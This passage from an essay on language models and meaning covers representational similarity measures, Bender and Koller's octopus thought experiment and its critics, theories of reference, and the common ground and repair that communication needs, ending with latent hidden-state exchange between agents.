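Two systems can also have the same neighbourhoods for different reasons. Suppose that in a set of photographs, all the birds are in the sky and all the fish are in dark water. A network that detects wings and fins and a network that detects only brightness will both separate the photographs into the same two groups, so their geometry will match even though only the first has information about the animals. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that contradictory findings in comparisons of primate vision with neural networks could have arisen because researchers drew incorrect conclusions about mechanism from RSA scores in this way. New photographs of birds on the ground would distinguish the two networks, so the choice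 of test items matters as much as the score.

### The octopus and its critics

Bender and Koller (2020) used a thought experiment to argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the messages so well that it can take the place of one of the people in everyday conversation. Then the other person sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for advice. The octopus knows only which words appear near "coconut" and "catapult", so Bender and Koller expect its imitation to fail.

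Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between a linguistic expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains the expressions but not the intentions. On this view, two models trained only on text could develop identical geometry without either understanding a word.

The thought experiment has not predicted the behaviour of current LLMs well. They can give sensible advice about catapults, partly because they learn from far more text than two people could exchange, and many also learn from images. But Bender and Koller's main claim is about meaning, and good advice doesn't directly refute it.

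Ramidi and Scharp suggest how an octopus could learn what the islanders' words refer to. If it had a camera, it could build an embedding space from its own images and look for a map between that space and the embedding space of the words, using only the shapes of the two spaces. Once the map worked for familiar things, the octopus could use it to produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one.

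Part of the objection still stands under this proposal, because the octopus needs the camera to connect it to the world. The proposal also requires a map between text and images made without any matched examples. Researchers have made such maps for everyday photographs by combining several models, but something missing from the octopus's experience, such as coconuts, would be a demanding test.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning does not require reference. They apply conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts. Part of the meaning of "dog", for instance, is that a dog is an animal. An LLM can learn such relations from text, and even words that refer to nothing, such as "unicorn", can have them.

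This is the strongest support for the first premise, but CKA and RSA don't compare the relations that the theory describes. Every dog is an animal, but many animals are not dogs. The cosine between the vectors for "dog" and "animal" is the same in both directions, so it can't represent that difference. A model may well represent it in other ways, such as in how it processes the two words in a sentence. To test whether two models share conceptual roles, researchers would therefore have to compare which conclusions the models draw, as well as how far apart their vectors are.

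Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, doubt that the theory applies to LLMs. They argue that the patterns in these models don't resemble the inferences it describes, and that the theory presupposes non-linguistic representations of the world, which text-trained models lack at the start. But they also cite evidence that models can acquire something similar. A model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predicted moves changed accordingly. The experiment shows that a model can recover and use the structure behind a sequence of symbols, but it doesn't establish whether the representation is about a physical board or only about the pattern of moves.

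A third reply accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that a speaker needs direct experience of the thing referred to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet "elm" refers to elms when they use it, because they belong to a community in which some people can. LLMs learn from text whose history leads back through its writers to elms, dogs and particular people. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that this history may be enough for a model's words to refer as well.

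If so, reference doesn't depend on geometry. Two models could both refer to elms even if one places elms near beeches and the other near furniture. Ramidi and Scharp also trace meaning to a causal history that runs through people, but they give structure a larger role. In their account, things that occur together in human experience lead people to use certain words together, and embeddings encode that pattern. The two views can therefore differ on a model that uses a word with the right history but whose associations for it are badly wrong.

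The main difficulty for Mandelkern and Linzen's view is saying how much of a link is enough. A parrot that repeats "elm" has also picked up the word from people, but few would say it is talking about trees. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names, a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. LLMs use words far more flexibly than parrots do, but whether they have such intentions is disputed.

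The view also applies more naturally to words than to the vectors that models pass to each other. People have used "elm" publicly for centuries, whereas a vector that two models learn to exchange for one task has a history only through that task and the text the models learned from. Cárdenas Piepereit accordingly claims to have transferred only a vehicle. A test for content would have to include new situations in which a word with similar associations would be wrong.

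### What communication needs besides a common code

Two people who use every word in the same way can still misunderstand each other, because they also need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and take each other to share. For example, a stranger who knows English perfectly wouldn't know where to go if told to meet at "the usual place at eight", though a friend would.

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how people build common ground. One person described abstract figures to a partner, who had the same figures in a different order and had to rearrange them to match. The describer used about 41 words per figure in the first round but only about 8 by the sixth, with the same figures. For example, a long description of a figure that looked like someone ice skating shrank to "the ice skater".

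In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), Schober and Clark had other people listen to such conversations and arrange the figures too. The listeners heard every word but made more mistakes than the partners. Both groups spoke the same language, so the difference must have come from taking part. A partner can object to an unclear description, and the describer adjusts to that partner's needs, not the listener's. The partly conversation-specific weights in the electrode study are consistent with this, though they could have other explanations.

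Listeners also have to work out why someone is speaking. "It's cold in here" describes a temperature, but a visitor who says it next to an open window probably wants someone to close the window. A translation that preserved the sentence's content would still leave the receiver to infer the request.

Philosophers disagree about whether LLMs have such communicative intentions. According to Freire and colleagues, Montemayor, writing about GPT-3, argued that LLMs have none because they lack goals of their own and can't take part in joint activities. Attah replies that they may have intentions in a weak sense, which requires only enough freedom to choose among possible outputs. Freire and colleagues doubt that a wide choice of outputs is sufficient. Montemayor's argument needs re-examining for agents that pursue a task over many steps and coordinate with other agents, although their goals still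 come largely from developers and users.

Finally, people need a way to notice and repair misunderstandings. Dingemanse and colleagues (2015) recorded informal conversation in 12 languages and found that people asked for clarification about once every 1.4 minutes on average. If one person says "Meet me by the bank" and the other asks "The river?", one more sentence can settle it. A common code makes such repairs possible, but someone still has to notice that there may be a misunderstanding.

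A model that receives hidden states may not notice when something is wrong with them. In the LatentMAS tests by Cheng and colleagues, receivers mostly followed a cache from the wrong example, and they could not ask whether it was the right one. Agents that exchange text can at least ask each other what they meant. Designers of latent channels would have to provide an equivalent, such as letting the receiver send back its interpretation for the sender to check.
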